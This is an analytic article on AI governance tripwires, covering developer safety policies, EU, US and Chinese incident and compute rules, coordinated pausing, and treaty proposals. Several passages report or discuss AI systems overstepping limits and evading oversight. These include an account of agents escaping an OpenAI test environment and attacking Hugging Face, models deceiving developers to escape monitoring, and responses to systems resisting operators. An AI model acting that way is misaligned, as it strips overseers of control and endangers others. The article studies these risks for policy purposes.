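# Automatic tripwires and pre-committed responses between AI developers and governments

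## What is a tripwire, and what makes a response automatic?

In AI governance, a tripwire is a rule, agreed in advance, that obliges someone to respond in a stated way when a measured event occurs. The event might be a training run of a certain size, a model that passes a test of dangerous skills, or a serious accident. The response might range from a notice to a shutdown. Frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the most capable level, have written such rules for themselves. It is harder for one rule to bind several developers, or developers and governments, because a party may then have to act on something that happened inside another organization.

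Suppose two developers and a government agree that if any model passes a stated test, all training above a stated size stops for 30 days. An agreement like this has to settle six things. The first is the trigger, which is what gets measured, here performance on the test. The second is the threshold, the value at which the trigger counts as met, here the pass mark. The third is who certifies that a model has crossed the threshold. The example doesn't specify this, and it could be the developer's own staff, an outside laboratory or a government institute. The fourth is who must act. Here both developers must, whichever of them trained the model, which makes this a joint trigger. The fifth is what they must do, called the pre-committed response. Here they must halt every run above a certain amount of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that go into training a model.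 The sixth is the stand-down condition, which ends the response, here the passing of 30 days.

The example leaves gaps that real drafts could easily share. The government has signed, but unless it trains models itself it has nothing to stop, so presumably its role is to certify or enforce. Training also resumes on day 31 whether or not anyone has learned anything about the model. Such gaps cause problems later. *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) points out that disagreement over where a threshold lies, or whether a model has crossed it, can block joint action. It adds that developers' published thresholds differ substantially and that nobody has a reliable way to confirm that a model has crossed one.

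### Two meanings of one word

The older meaning is military. *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021) defines a tripwire force as a body of troops too small to stop an attack or slow it much. Its job is to draw a larger power into the fight. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his book *Arms and Influence*, took West Berlin as his example. The 7,000 American troops there, or 12,000 Allied ones, could not have held the city against the Soviet army. "Bluntly, they can die", he wrote, and after that the United States could not have let the matter rest. (*The Truth About Tripwires* disputes that such small forces deter anyone.)

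Schelling made two observations about Berlin, one about the trigger and one about the response, that apply to any tripwire. The western sector was clearly defined and had Western troops in it, which left little room to argue about whether an attack had happened. The commitment to the city as a whole was vaguer, and when the Wall went up, the Western powers chose the lenient reading of their obligation. But even for the western sector, nobody had specified the military response. The United States threatened to start a process that might quickly get out of hand.

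The AI meaning took shape in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). Its author, Holden Karnofsky, had earlier worked on company safety policies with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In an if-then commitment, a developer promises to have safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delay release or further development if those safeguards are missing. The phrase came from elsewhere. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, credits the recommendation for such commitments to a policy paper in *Science* by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others.

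The "if" in such a promise is a tripwire capability. The Carnegie Endowment essay's example is the ability to coach a malicious person, step by step, until he has a substantial chance (greater than 10 percent, say) of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In the example, this person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. If a model can do this, the developer may offer it only in settings where a determined user would reliably fail to extract the advice, and may store it only where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that cannot do both should not deploy the model or even keep it. Since tests are imperfect, the developer can leave a buffer and act when results suggest the capability is near. The response ends when the safeguards exist, which is a better stand-down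 condition than a date, though nobody can predict how long that will take.

Which capabilities deserve this treatment? Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, looked for ones that might arrive fairly soon and that carry either a nontrivial chance of more than $100 billion in damage or a substantial chance of more than $10 billion. The safeguards also have to be hard to build, because a developer can simply put cheap ones in place now. And the damage has to stay high after society reacts. Large-scale fraud fails on that count, since the first incidents might push banks into better detection before losses grew too large. His six candidates were:

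- advising a nonexpert on a chemical or biological weapon of mass destruction
- helping a moderately resourced state program to deploy far more damaging ones
- making professional persuasion dramatically more cost-effective
- strengthening such a state's cyber operations
- speeding up the discovery or exploitation of valuable software flaws
- automating AI research itself, or dramatically accelerating it

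He also wanted each description to be exact enough to guide a "limit eval", the hardest test of the capability that anyone could in principle run. Company policies of the time used phrases like "meaningfully improved assistance", which leave testers to guess how much improvement counts as meaningful.

Karnofsky uses "tripwire" for the capability alone. A working rule also needs a response, so in its fuller sense "tripwire" means a trigger together with its pre-committed response.

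A garrison succeeds as a tripwire if nobody ever attacks it. With a tripwire capability, the developer may well reach it through its own work, and the rule succeeds if the safeguards are ready that day. No one has to predict the date, which is why Mengesha and colleagues describe evaluations under such a scheme as tripwires rather than forecasts. Berlin also had a clear trigger and a vague response, whereas in the early AI policies the trigger was vague. A joint trigger between rivals has something of both meanings, because the 30-day rule gives time to examine a model and also changes what each developer expects the other to do.

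Nobody promised in 2020 to pause AI development if certain warning signs appeared, so nobody is obliged to pause today. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues that companies should pause now anyway, because a cautious person writing rules in 2020 would have included signs of deceptive or misaligned behavior, and models have since shown them or nearly shown them. This has some force as an argument about prudence, but it doesn't establish an obligation.

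### Sorting triggers and responses

Triggers differ in what somebody has to measure, and also in when the answer becomes available.

| Trigger | Example | When the parties can know |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | A run above a stated number of FLOP | Before the run, from the developer's plans |
| Capability | A model passes a test of weapons advice | After testing, during or after training |
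| Deployment | A developer releases a model or starts using it internally | When the developer decides |
| Incident | An outsider steals a model's weights | Afterwards, if anyone notices |
| Elapsed time | A set number of days since training ended | From the outset |

Compute is the easiest of these to count but the weakest indicator of danger. Elapsed time usually works alongside another trigger. In a waiting period, for example, nobody may use a newly trained model for a given purpose until a fixed time has passed. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) similarly combines capability with time. It defines "pacing" as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AI above a specified capability level.

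Designers of incident triggers face an awkward choice about whether to require actual harm. Most legal definitions do require it. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) used eight criteria to sort incidents into "escalate", "alert" and "discard", and tested the scheme on ten cases. It escalates some events immediately, whether or not they cause harm: AI assistance with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, theft of model weights, and a developer's loss of control over its model. The researchers took the idea from the World Health Organization's rules, which require states to report even a single case of smallpox.

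Some harms are ongoing, so there is no single event to set off a trigger. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's figure that about 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, some 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. A trigger based only on whether such harm exists would fire permanently and soon become useless. They propose watching for an abnormal change in the rate or severity of the harm.

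Responses run from mild to drastic. The mildest is notice to other parties, either advance notice that someone will probably cross a threshold or take a response, or incident notice after a harmful event. The next steps up are added safeguards, like those in the weapons example, then a pause, then a restriction imposed by a state. RadarFirst, a compliance vendor, describes one such restriction, a US export-control directive on foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Although the directive covered only foreign nationals, Anthropic said that to comply it had to switch the models off for every customer. The most drastic response is sabotage, in which a state damages the computers or training runs of a developer it cannot otherwise stop.

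Tiered planning also exists outside AI companies. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) finds that AI companies' tiered, pre-planned safeguards align closely with the proactive phases of China's emergency response framework. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, sets out three classes of response to AI systems that have escaped human control. For a system working against its operators, the lowest class is closer monitoring and isolation, the middle is cutting off networks and computing power, and the highest is shutting down critical infrastructure such as electricity and accepting catastrophic side effects.

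### Degrees of automaticity

A response is more automatic when the rule leaves people less room to decide whether to respond once the trigger is met. In the least automatic arrangements, the parties promise only to talk. One example is the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence," which President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed in September 2026. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, in Homeland Security News Wire, points out that the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt certain controls, and that the word "will" appears only where they commit to meeting regularly. The author, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies for the US government, would have struck out both "believe" and "should."

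A rule can also fix the trigger and leave the response open. According to the Carnegie Endowment essay, Google DeepMind's 2024 framework defined critical capability levels, and the company then chose the safeguards case by case. A firmer rule sets a default response that somebody can override. The same essay suggests that early voluntary promises include an escape clause, which would let a developer stop complying if a rival outside the scheme is close to building more capable models. It matters who can override the default. If either developer in the 30-day agreement can invoke such a clause alone, the pause lasts only while both want it to continue.

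At the strong end nobody can stop the response. *The Moral Check* (2026) proposes a gate for deploying a model *m* that takes the form of a product:

$$G(m) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \mathbb{I}(m \text{ has not breached threshold } t_i)$$

Each factor is 1 if the model stayed within that threshold during red-teaming (testing by people who try to make it misbehave) and 0 if it did not. A single zero makes the whole product zero, so the model loses its permission to deploy regardless of its other results. The case for this design is that people who supervise automated systems grow complacent, and that a decision this important is safer if they don't make it.

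Armies made some responses automatic decades ago. Schelling describes a 1949 Norwegian directive that told officers to mobilize after an armed attack whether or not the government gave the order, and to assume that any order to stop was false. A 1940 Swiss order told every soldier to treat word of surrender as enemy propaganda. Schelling thought such arrangements might make resistance more credible but could also be "quite dangerous". Logistics can have the same effect without any rule. In a passage that the blog Isegoria (2026) reprints, Schelling describes the railroads and army reserves of 1914 as a mobilization mechanism that was hard to stop once it had started.

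Even the strictest of these designs depends on some human judgment earlier in the process. The product above is arithmetic, but a person on the red team still has to decide whether the model breached a threshold. In the 30-day agreement, an official who dislikes the pause can question the test instead of refusing the pause outright. A more automatic response gives more power to whoever certifies that the threshold was crossed. For this reason, Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, wants developers and agencies to disclose both the trigger and how they would turn a signal into an action.

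Gruetzemacher argues that how automatic a response should be depends on whether there is an opponent. For accidents, he recommends circuit breakers, which are automatic interventions like a stock-market halt or a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown, because an accident stops once something breaks the chain of interactions behind it. For an AI system that is resisting its operators, he prefers deliberate steps that someone authorizes one at a time, because the system will adapt to a fixed response. The same reasoning probably applies to human parties, since a developer that knows exactly where the threshold lies can stop just short of it.

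### Who is bound to whom

A tripwire between developers is a contract among competitors, which creates legal risk. After Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow down together, Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warned that US antitrust law may treat such a deal as an agreement to restrict output. The law firm therefore considers government engagement important. That may be reason enough for the government in the 30-day example to sign, even though it has no training of its own to stop.

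A government can usually compel a developer to act, but it may choose not to. Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, reports that under the White House accord the companies agreed to embed outside experts who can blow the whistle. Trump said the companies would be "policing each other", which would return enforcement to the competitors.

No higher authority can compel governments to keep their agreements with one another. *There Is a Solution to AI's Existential Risk Problem* proposes a treaty that takes effect if dangerous capabilities appear, and predicts that the signatories will check on one another out of self-interest. Relations between governments are the closest to Schelling's Berlin example, and the ones in which sabotage is a real possibility.

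### What a crisis is

A crisis here means a short period in which parties must act on poor information about a danger and about each other. The AI incidents of summer 2026 show how poor the information about the danger can be. Holland & Knight recount that in July about 1,200 AI agents escaped their test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, another AI company. Sanger observes that people discovered nearly all of that summer's cases after the fact.

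Ignorance about the other parties is a separate problem that better testing would not solve. Mengesha expects that in a crisis the critical conversations will happen for the first time, or between people who do not know how the others reason. According to Chatham House, the London policy institute, authority tends to concentrate in a few hands at such moments. Those in charge can then decide quickly if others accept their authority as legitimate; otherwise, responses fragment or stall.

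A tripwire lets people make one decision earlier, in a calmer period, but they still have much to do in a hurry. Suppose the second developer learns on a Friday evening that the first one's model has passed the test, but has not seen the results. They may be a false alarm, meaning that the trigger fired when the danger it stands for was absent, or the first developer may have found a convenient time to make a rival stop. The second developer must halt its own largest run by Monday, and the government does not yet know whether either company has stopped.

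## Which triggers already bind AI developers and governments?

No rule in force in December 2026 would put the second developer in that position. If the first developer's model passed a test for a dangerous capability, the first developer might have to file a report or add safeguards, but its rival could carry on training. Most existing rules are promises that companies wrote for themselves or laws that draw on those promises.

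### What the companies have promised

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic was the first company to publish a framework of this kind, and 11 others have since adopted similar ones. Anthropic's first version, from September 2023, contained a plain tripwire under which the company would pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level.

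The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (version 3.4, July 2026) is looser. For each capability threshold, it lists what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. The industry recommendations bind nobody, and Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The two lists can differ widely. If a model could stand in for the scarce specialists who know how to design new biological weapons, Anthropic plans to cover more uses with protections at least as strong as its present ones. It recommends that the industry show that even well-funded attackers would be unlikely to misuse or steal such a model, which would probably take security close to SL4, a demanding level defined by the research organization RAND.

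The threshold for automated AI research has the most elaborate definition. Anthropic counts it as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. It also counts it as met if AI progress doubles its pace and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, the usual combined gain is ninefold, and the doubled pace gives

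$$(3 \times 3)^2 = 81$$

which is a good deal more than eighteenfold. In July Anthropic ruled out one reading of this test. If AI tools merely offset a slowdown from other causes, so that overall progress stays level, the threshold is not met.

The definition covers a doubling that Anthropic either observes or expects, so a forecast can trigger it, and one now has. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a company filing of November 10, 2026, which says that Anthropic has met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. A document dated one day earlier and published with Anthropic's newest model, Mythos 5.2, says that the model itself does not meet the threshold, though Anthropic is uncertain about this.

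Both statements can be true, but together they make it unclear what the policy now requires of Anthropic. Several duties, such as an outside review of any risk report with significant redactions, apply only to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed this threshold. Those duties may not have started, because a finding about the company's future rate of progress does not necessarily identify a particular model.

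The deadlines also depend on Anthropic's own conclusions. It publishes a risk report every three to six months. If it determines between reports that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models it has already written about, it has 30 days to publish an analysis. The 30 days start when Anthropic makes that determination, however long the model has had the capability. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, have the final say on whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about it. Outsiders can disagree in public, but the policy doesn't oblige Anthropic to adopt a reviewer's finding. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but finds it plausible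 that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) sorts dangerous capabilities into two levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development. The company's leadership makes the decisions, with advice from an internal safety group. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to change its safety rules (*OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*). Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) sets alert thresholds that a model reaches before the critical capability levels. Once a model reaches a critical level, the company must approve a written case for its safety before releasing it.

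According to Mengesha, these three companies firmly promise in their policies to halt or withhold deployment if the required safeguards are missing. This description fits Anthropic's older policy better than its current one.

### When a rival's conduct is the trigger

Each of the three frameworks also has a clause about what other developers do. In an appendix, Anthropic commits to delaying development and deployment as needed if it has built, or will imminently build, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay would last until Anthropic can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

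Anthropic needs clear evidence to start the delay, but to end it, Anthropic only has to stop believing it has a lead. In principle, a rumor about a rival's training run could be enough to end the delay.

Under another clause in the appendix, if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor at this level can show that its risks are contained, it will match or exceed their protections, and will delay until it can. This could help careful companies hold one another to a standard, but it requires evidence about every competitor and doesn't apply if even one is careless. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor has weak safeguards, which is probably the most likely case. Anthropic may still pause in such a race, as Anthropic (2026) made explicit when it revised the policy in April, but it has not promised to.

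OpenAI's more direct clause allows it to lower its own safeguards if a rival releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind says more vaguely that its adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether similar organizations adopt similar ones.

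Whereas an ordinary tripwire imposes a restriction when there is evidence of danger, these clauses remove one when there is evidence that a rival is being careless or has caught up. For example, a developer might be holding back a model because it cannot yet prevent the model from helping to make a weapon. If a competitor then releases a similar model with weak protections, the rule gives the first developer more freedom, even though its own model is as dangerous as before and the world now contains a second dangerous model.

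There is a serious case for writing rules this way. Anthropic argues that if one developer stops alone, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. A delay that leaves total risk unchanged or raises it is hard to justify. A company that states its exit conditions in advance is also more honest than one that promises an unconditional pause and abandons it under pressure.

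The company that gains from the exit also decides whether the conditions hold. Anthropic concedes that it will often not know which of its scenarios applies. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival should limit how far OpenAI weakens its safeguards, but only if it can see the rival's. Mengesha found an earlier Anthropic clause conditional and transparent in the way he recommends, but called it "a relaxation of commitments rather than improving mitigation", which seems right.

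### What the law requires

The clearest compute trigger in force is in the EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than $10^{25}$ FLOP. Under Article 52, the developer must then notify the European Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets this condition or it becomes known that it will. Since companies plan their computing power well ahead, a developer may have to notify the Commission before it starts training.

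A developer can argue in the notice that its model is an exception. Unless the Commission agrees, the developer has to evaluate the model, reduce its systemic risks, protect it against cyberattack and report serious incidents without undue delay. Crossing the threshold does not stop a training run. The Commission can later request that a developer restrict or withdraw a model, but it decides case by case.

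A voluntary code of practice, which developers can use to show compliance, sets specific deadlines for the vague requirement to report "without undue delay". *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares this code with American and Chinese rules. The code allows two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for serious cybersecurity breaches, and sets other deadlines for other harms. It also requires developers to define tiers of risk, including at least one that no current model has reached, and to estimate when their models might pass the highest.

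The United States also once had a federal compute trigger. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP, ten times the European figure. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the policy database AGORA lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*.

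California's SB 53, which took effect on January 1, 2026, keeps the number but uses it to decide which companies the law covers. A company that trains a model with more than $10^{26}$ FLOP is a frontier developer. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. This gives a company's own tripwires some legal force, because the state attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The company can still change the framework, but it must publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

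SB 53 also requires a frontier developer to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a theft that injures no one doesn't trigger a report. But a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count before anyone is hurt, if it happens outside a test and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

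New York's RAISE Act similarly requires large developers to publish and implement frameworks, and it gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident. The act is not yet in effect. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its effective date as January 1, 2027. Zhang and colleagues note that a December 2025 executive order does not preempt state laws like these, and that preemption would generally require an act of Congress.

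The reporting deadlines are fairly short, but they start at different moments and cover different events. A single event could lead to a report to Brussels within two days and one to Sacramento within fifteen, or to only one of the two.

### Federal promises without a penalty

The US federal government now relies on cooperation. An executive order of June 2, 2026, led to a scheme that lets companies submit advanced models for government testing up to 30 days before release. Goryachev (2026), in *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary*, reports that officials reviewed the scheme with Meta, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in August, and that the threshold for testing is classified. A secret threshold is harder to stay just below, but it keeps outsiders from checking whether a model should have been submitted. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google welcomed the June order.

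The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29. Business Standard's *US AI accord* lists its four layers. Each company is to run technical and operational controls on its models and empower an internal team to check whether they work. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the problems get fixed.

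A company's obligations under the accord don't depend on a measured event, so they would stay the same even if its model broke into a hospital network. The accord has no threshold, penalty, common auditor or agreed test.

It still has some value for later rules. An outside evaluator with real access could one day certify that a model had crossed a threshold, and the signatories could use their regular meetings on standards to agree on a trigger, though they are not obliged to.

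### China's emergency rules

China's binding trigger is public release, so a model used only inside a company does not activate it. Under measures that took effect in August 2023, a company must register its model and pass a security assessment before launching a generative AI service that could influence public opinion or mobilize society. The test of the model's behavior is broad and political, covering core socialist values and discrimination as well as reliability.

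China's government has also included AI in its general emergency planning. A national plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents, along with earthquakes and infectious diseases, as matters for monitoring and prevention. The Emergency Response Law divides how emergencies are handled into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. In September 2025 the national standards committee TC260 issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI, with ten categories of incident and four levels of severity. They recommend that providers automatically monitor their models' inputs and outputs. A revision of the Cybersecurity Law the following month added language on monitoring and assessing AI risks.

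This is more detailed than anything in the American accord, but much of it is guidance. The April 2025 standard for generative AI services, which sets numerical test thresholds across 31 categories of risk, is also a recommended standard. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security failures. They urge regulators to require frontier developers to evaluate catastrophic risks and to maintain policies like those of Western companies.

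A voluntary Chinese framework comes closer to a capability tripwire. Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published it in July 2025, with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. A model that nears a yellow line gets stronger protection and more oversight, and one that crosses a red line can face limits on further development or release. One of the red lines is lowering the barriers to acquiring harmful biological agents. By contrast, the 17 Chinese companies that signed safety commitments in December 2024 promised to test models before release but didn't specify what result would stop a release.

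### Does any rule oblige several parties to act?

The table compares these rules. In the last column, an official who only receives a report is not counted as having to act.

| Rule | Trigger | Response | Deadline | Who can override it | Must anyone else act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Company finds a threshold crossed or a much riskier internal model | Planned safeguards and a published analysis; delay in limited cases | 30 days for the analysis | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | No |
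| OpenAI, April 2025 version | High or Critical capability | Safeguards | Before release if High, during development if Critical | Company leadership | No |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 version | Alert threshold or critical capability level | Response plan and safety case | Before release | Company governance body | No |
| EU AI Act, compute | Training above $10^{25}$ FLOP | Notice, then systemic-risk duties | Two weeks | Commission, if the developer makes its case | Commission rules on any exception |
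| EU AI Act, incidents | Serious incident | Report | Without undue delay; two or five days for some harms under the code | No one | No |
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | Report | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | No one | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Safety incident | Report | 72 hours | No one | No |
| US testing scheme | Classified threshold | Government testing | Up to 30 days before release | The developer, by declining | No |
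| White House accord | None | Standing controls and audits | None | Each company | No |
| China's 2023 measures | Public launch of a covered service | Registration and security assessment | Before launch | Regulator | Regulator reviews the model |
| China's AI emergency guidelines | Incident, by severity | Four-phase response | Varies | Guidance only | Guidance only |

Existing rules mostly oblige a party to report or to add safeguards, and none obliges several parties to act together. Anthropic also promises a delay in some circumstances, and a Chinese regulator can keep a service off the market, but these responses depend heavily on somebody's judgment at the time.

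The second half holds up better. The EU threshold binds many companies, but it applies to each one separately. If one developer passes $10^{25}$ FLOP, its rivals take on no new duties. The closest thing to a joint trigger is probably China's emergency system, which is meant to assign responsibilities and mobilize resources across many bodies. Several of them would presumably have to act together in a declared emergency, but the system covers disasters in general, and no measured AI capability sets it off. The companies' rival clauses tie one developer's duties to another's conduct, but mostly to let a developer do less. Anthropic's 14-day waiting period binds only Anthropic.

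Even news of an event does not easily reach other developers. Starting in 2027, California's emergency office will publish what it learns in an anonymized, aggregated annual report. That may help researchers, but it will not help a company whose model has the same fault this week. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomes an incident hotline between the United States and China as a step, but the hotline carries information without committing either government to a response. Most countries have less than this. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) examined public information on 24 countries up to August 2026 and found that fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

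Mengesha reached a similar finding about the companies, whose triggers he describes as "internally focused and siloed by hazard category". As a result, they work well for controlling one organization's release decisions but poorly for incidents that cross organizations or hazard categories. His examples include a model that copies itself out of its developer's systems but then fails to improve itself, and a cyberattack that disables a biological laboratory's safety procedures. Both would require several organizations to respond, but the frameworks have no explicit trigger for any of them to do so.

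He blames incentives more than oversight. Society as a whole benefits from being ready for a shared crisis, but the burden falls on whichever company slows down or pays for standby capacity. Companies also gain from staying vague, because they lose bargaining power with regulators and competitors when they put a trigger in writing.

His remedy is a public registry of planned responses. An authority would describe a set of possible crises, and developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would then do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. A company that filed a good plan might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and one that failed to act when its declared trigger was met could forfeit a bond.

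With such a registry, the second developer would know what the first had said it would do, but would still choose its own response. Mengesha thinks transparency without a legal commitment may be enough to improve coordination substantially. This is plausible for parties that want to cooperate and lack only information, but less so for two companies that each hope the other will stop first.

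## What joint triggers have been proposed?

A registry leaves each developer free to choose its response. Coordinated pausing would take most of that freedom away. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett described it in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), and it is still the clearest design for a joint trigger, because one developer's test result obliges its competitors to stop too. The scheme has five steps:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
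2. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers receive notice and pause related work of their own.
4. Researchers analyze the capability, and developers put precautions in place.
5. Developers resume only after they reach certain safety thresholds.

A model fails one of these tests if it shows the dangerous capability. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) says the tests might cover a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, deceive, acquire weapons or spread copies of itself.

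In the Friday-evening example, the second developer would have to stop its run, as under the 30-day rule. But the pause would last until developers could show adequate safety, so nobody would know in advance when the run could restart.

Alaga and Schuett proposed four versions of the scheme. In the weakest, pausing is voluntary and only public pressure pushes developers to do it. In the second, developers agree among themselves to pause under certain conditions. In the third, a single auditor tests every developer's models, and the developers agree to pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

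Who certifies a failure matters a good deal, because a developer that tests its own model can keep a bad result quiet or choose an easier test. A shared auditor makes this harder and already deals with every company that needs to know about a failure, but a mistake by that auditor could halt an industry. A law adds penalties, but only for companies within the government's jurisdiction.

The best argument for a joint pause is that it makes it easier for developers to be honest. A developer that stops alone loses ground to its rivals, so it has a reason not to look too hard for bad results. It loses much less if the rivals must stop too. But the rivals then have to stop because of a result that they didn't produce and may not be able to inspect. They will also argue about what counts as "related" work. A developer can carry on under another label if the term covers only work on the capability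 in question, but a definition that includes everything that might produce the capability would cover most frontier training.

Alaga and Schuett thought the scheme promising, but warned of practical and legal obstacles, antitrust law above all.

### Treaties that count computing power

Treaty drafters have mostly preferred triggers based on compute, partly because the supply of advanced chips depends on a small number of companies. An early example is Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), which drew on the nuclear non-proliferation and chemical weapons treaties to draft a global moratorium on dangerous AI development.

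The proposals set their thresholds in FLOP, but at very different levels. Scholefield and colleagues found proposed thresholds of $10^{21}$ FLOP (Miotti and Wasil), $10^{23}$ (Tolga Bilge), $10^{24}$ (Robert Trager and others) and $10^{25}$ (the campaign group PauseAI). The highest is 10,000 times the lowest. Some plans have several tiers. Under Bilge's, only a joint international laboratory could train models above $10^{23}$ FLOP, and nobody could train one above $2.5 \times 10^{25}$.

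Scholefield and colleagues propose a conditional treaty under which a developer may exceed a compute threshold as long as auditors accept the risk. Government AI safety institutes would set and revise the threshold. Public bodies with deep access to the model would test it at intervals during development, and accredited private firms could check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found the risk unacceptable, member states would have to make sure development paused, presumably until the institutes changed their verdict.

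The compute threshold therefore only determines which models get tested. The institutes' judgment of the evidence triggers the pause, which applies only to the model they examined, so a competitor with a different model does not have to stop.

It is unclear whether tests can support such a verdict. Scholefield and colleagues quote Britain's institute as saying that tests cannot yet certify a system as safe. They also report Luca Righetti's argument that a model that can't answer hard biology questions probably wouldn't help someone make a weapon, but one that can answer them might not help much either. He would start with the evidence that would convince a policymaker to pause, such as a randomized trial of whether nonexperts could make a bioweapon with the model's help, and design practical tests from there.

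Miotti and Wasil would instead make the developer prove that its model is safe. Training would then stop when the evidence is unclear, whereas it would continue if the government had to prove danger. The conditional treaty states that the institutes should be convinced that the risk is acceptable, but it requires a pause only if they determine that it is not. It therefore gives no clear instruction for when an institute remains unsure, which seems the most likely case for a new model.

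The treaty would need the United States and China as members. Scholefield and colleagues concede that governments might act only after people have seen concrete harm, so they want mandatory incident reporting first.

A stricter draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) begins monitoring at $10^{22}$ FLOP, a thousandth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. The drafters calculate that 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip for AI, would take around a week to do this much. That implies a speed per chip of

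$$\frac{10^{22}}{16 \times 604{,}800 \text{ seconds}} \approx 10^{15} \text{ operations per second}$$

If each chip rents for $3 an hour, the run would cost about $8,000. The drafters chose the threshold so that hobbyists would not cross it by accident, but many university laboratories could cross it if they chose to.

The draft also prohibits post-training, meaning the further training of a finished model, above $10^{23}$ FLOP for models that existed before the agreement. People have already downloaded many such models, so a treaty can't stop their use, but it can prevent large modifications. The draft also restricts research into better algorithms. The drafters say they would rather limit what a model can do than how much computing went into it, but they chose compute because it is relatively easy to define and measure.

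The cap is closer to a fixed limit than to a tripwire, because it applies equally to every developer from the first day, whatever anyone else's model can do. No one has to persuade a rival to stop in the middle of a run. However, the cap also stops large runs that would have been harmless.

### Putting the response in the chips

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a Compute Pause Button. Governments would cap training compute and require licenses for advanced chips. The chips could have a tamper-proof limit on operations, or run only under a license that authorities can revoke. The hardware could shut down a large cluster, remotely or automatically, if it exceeded the cap. A global registry would record where the chips are, cloud companies would verify their customers' identities, and inspectors would look for cheating afterwards.

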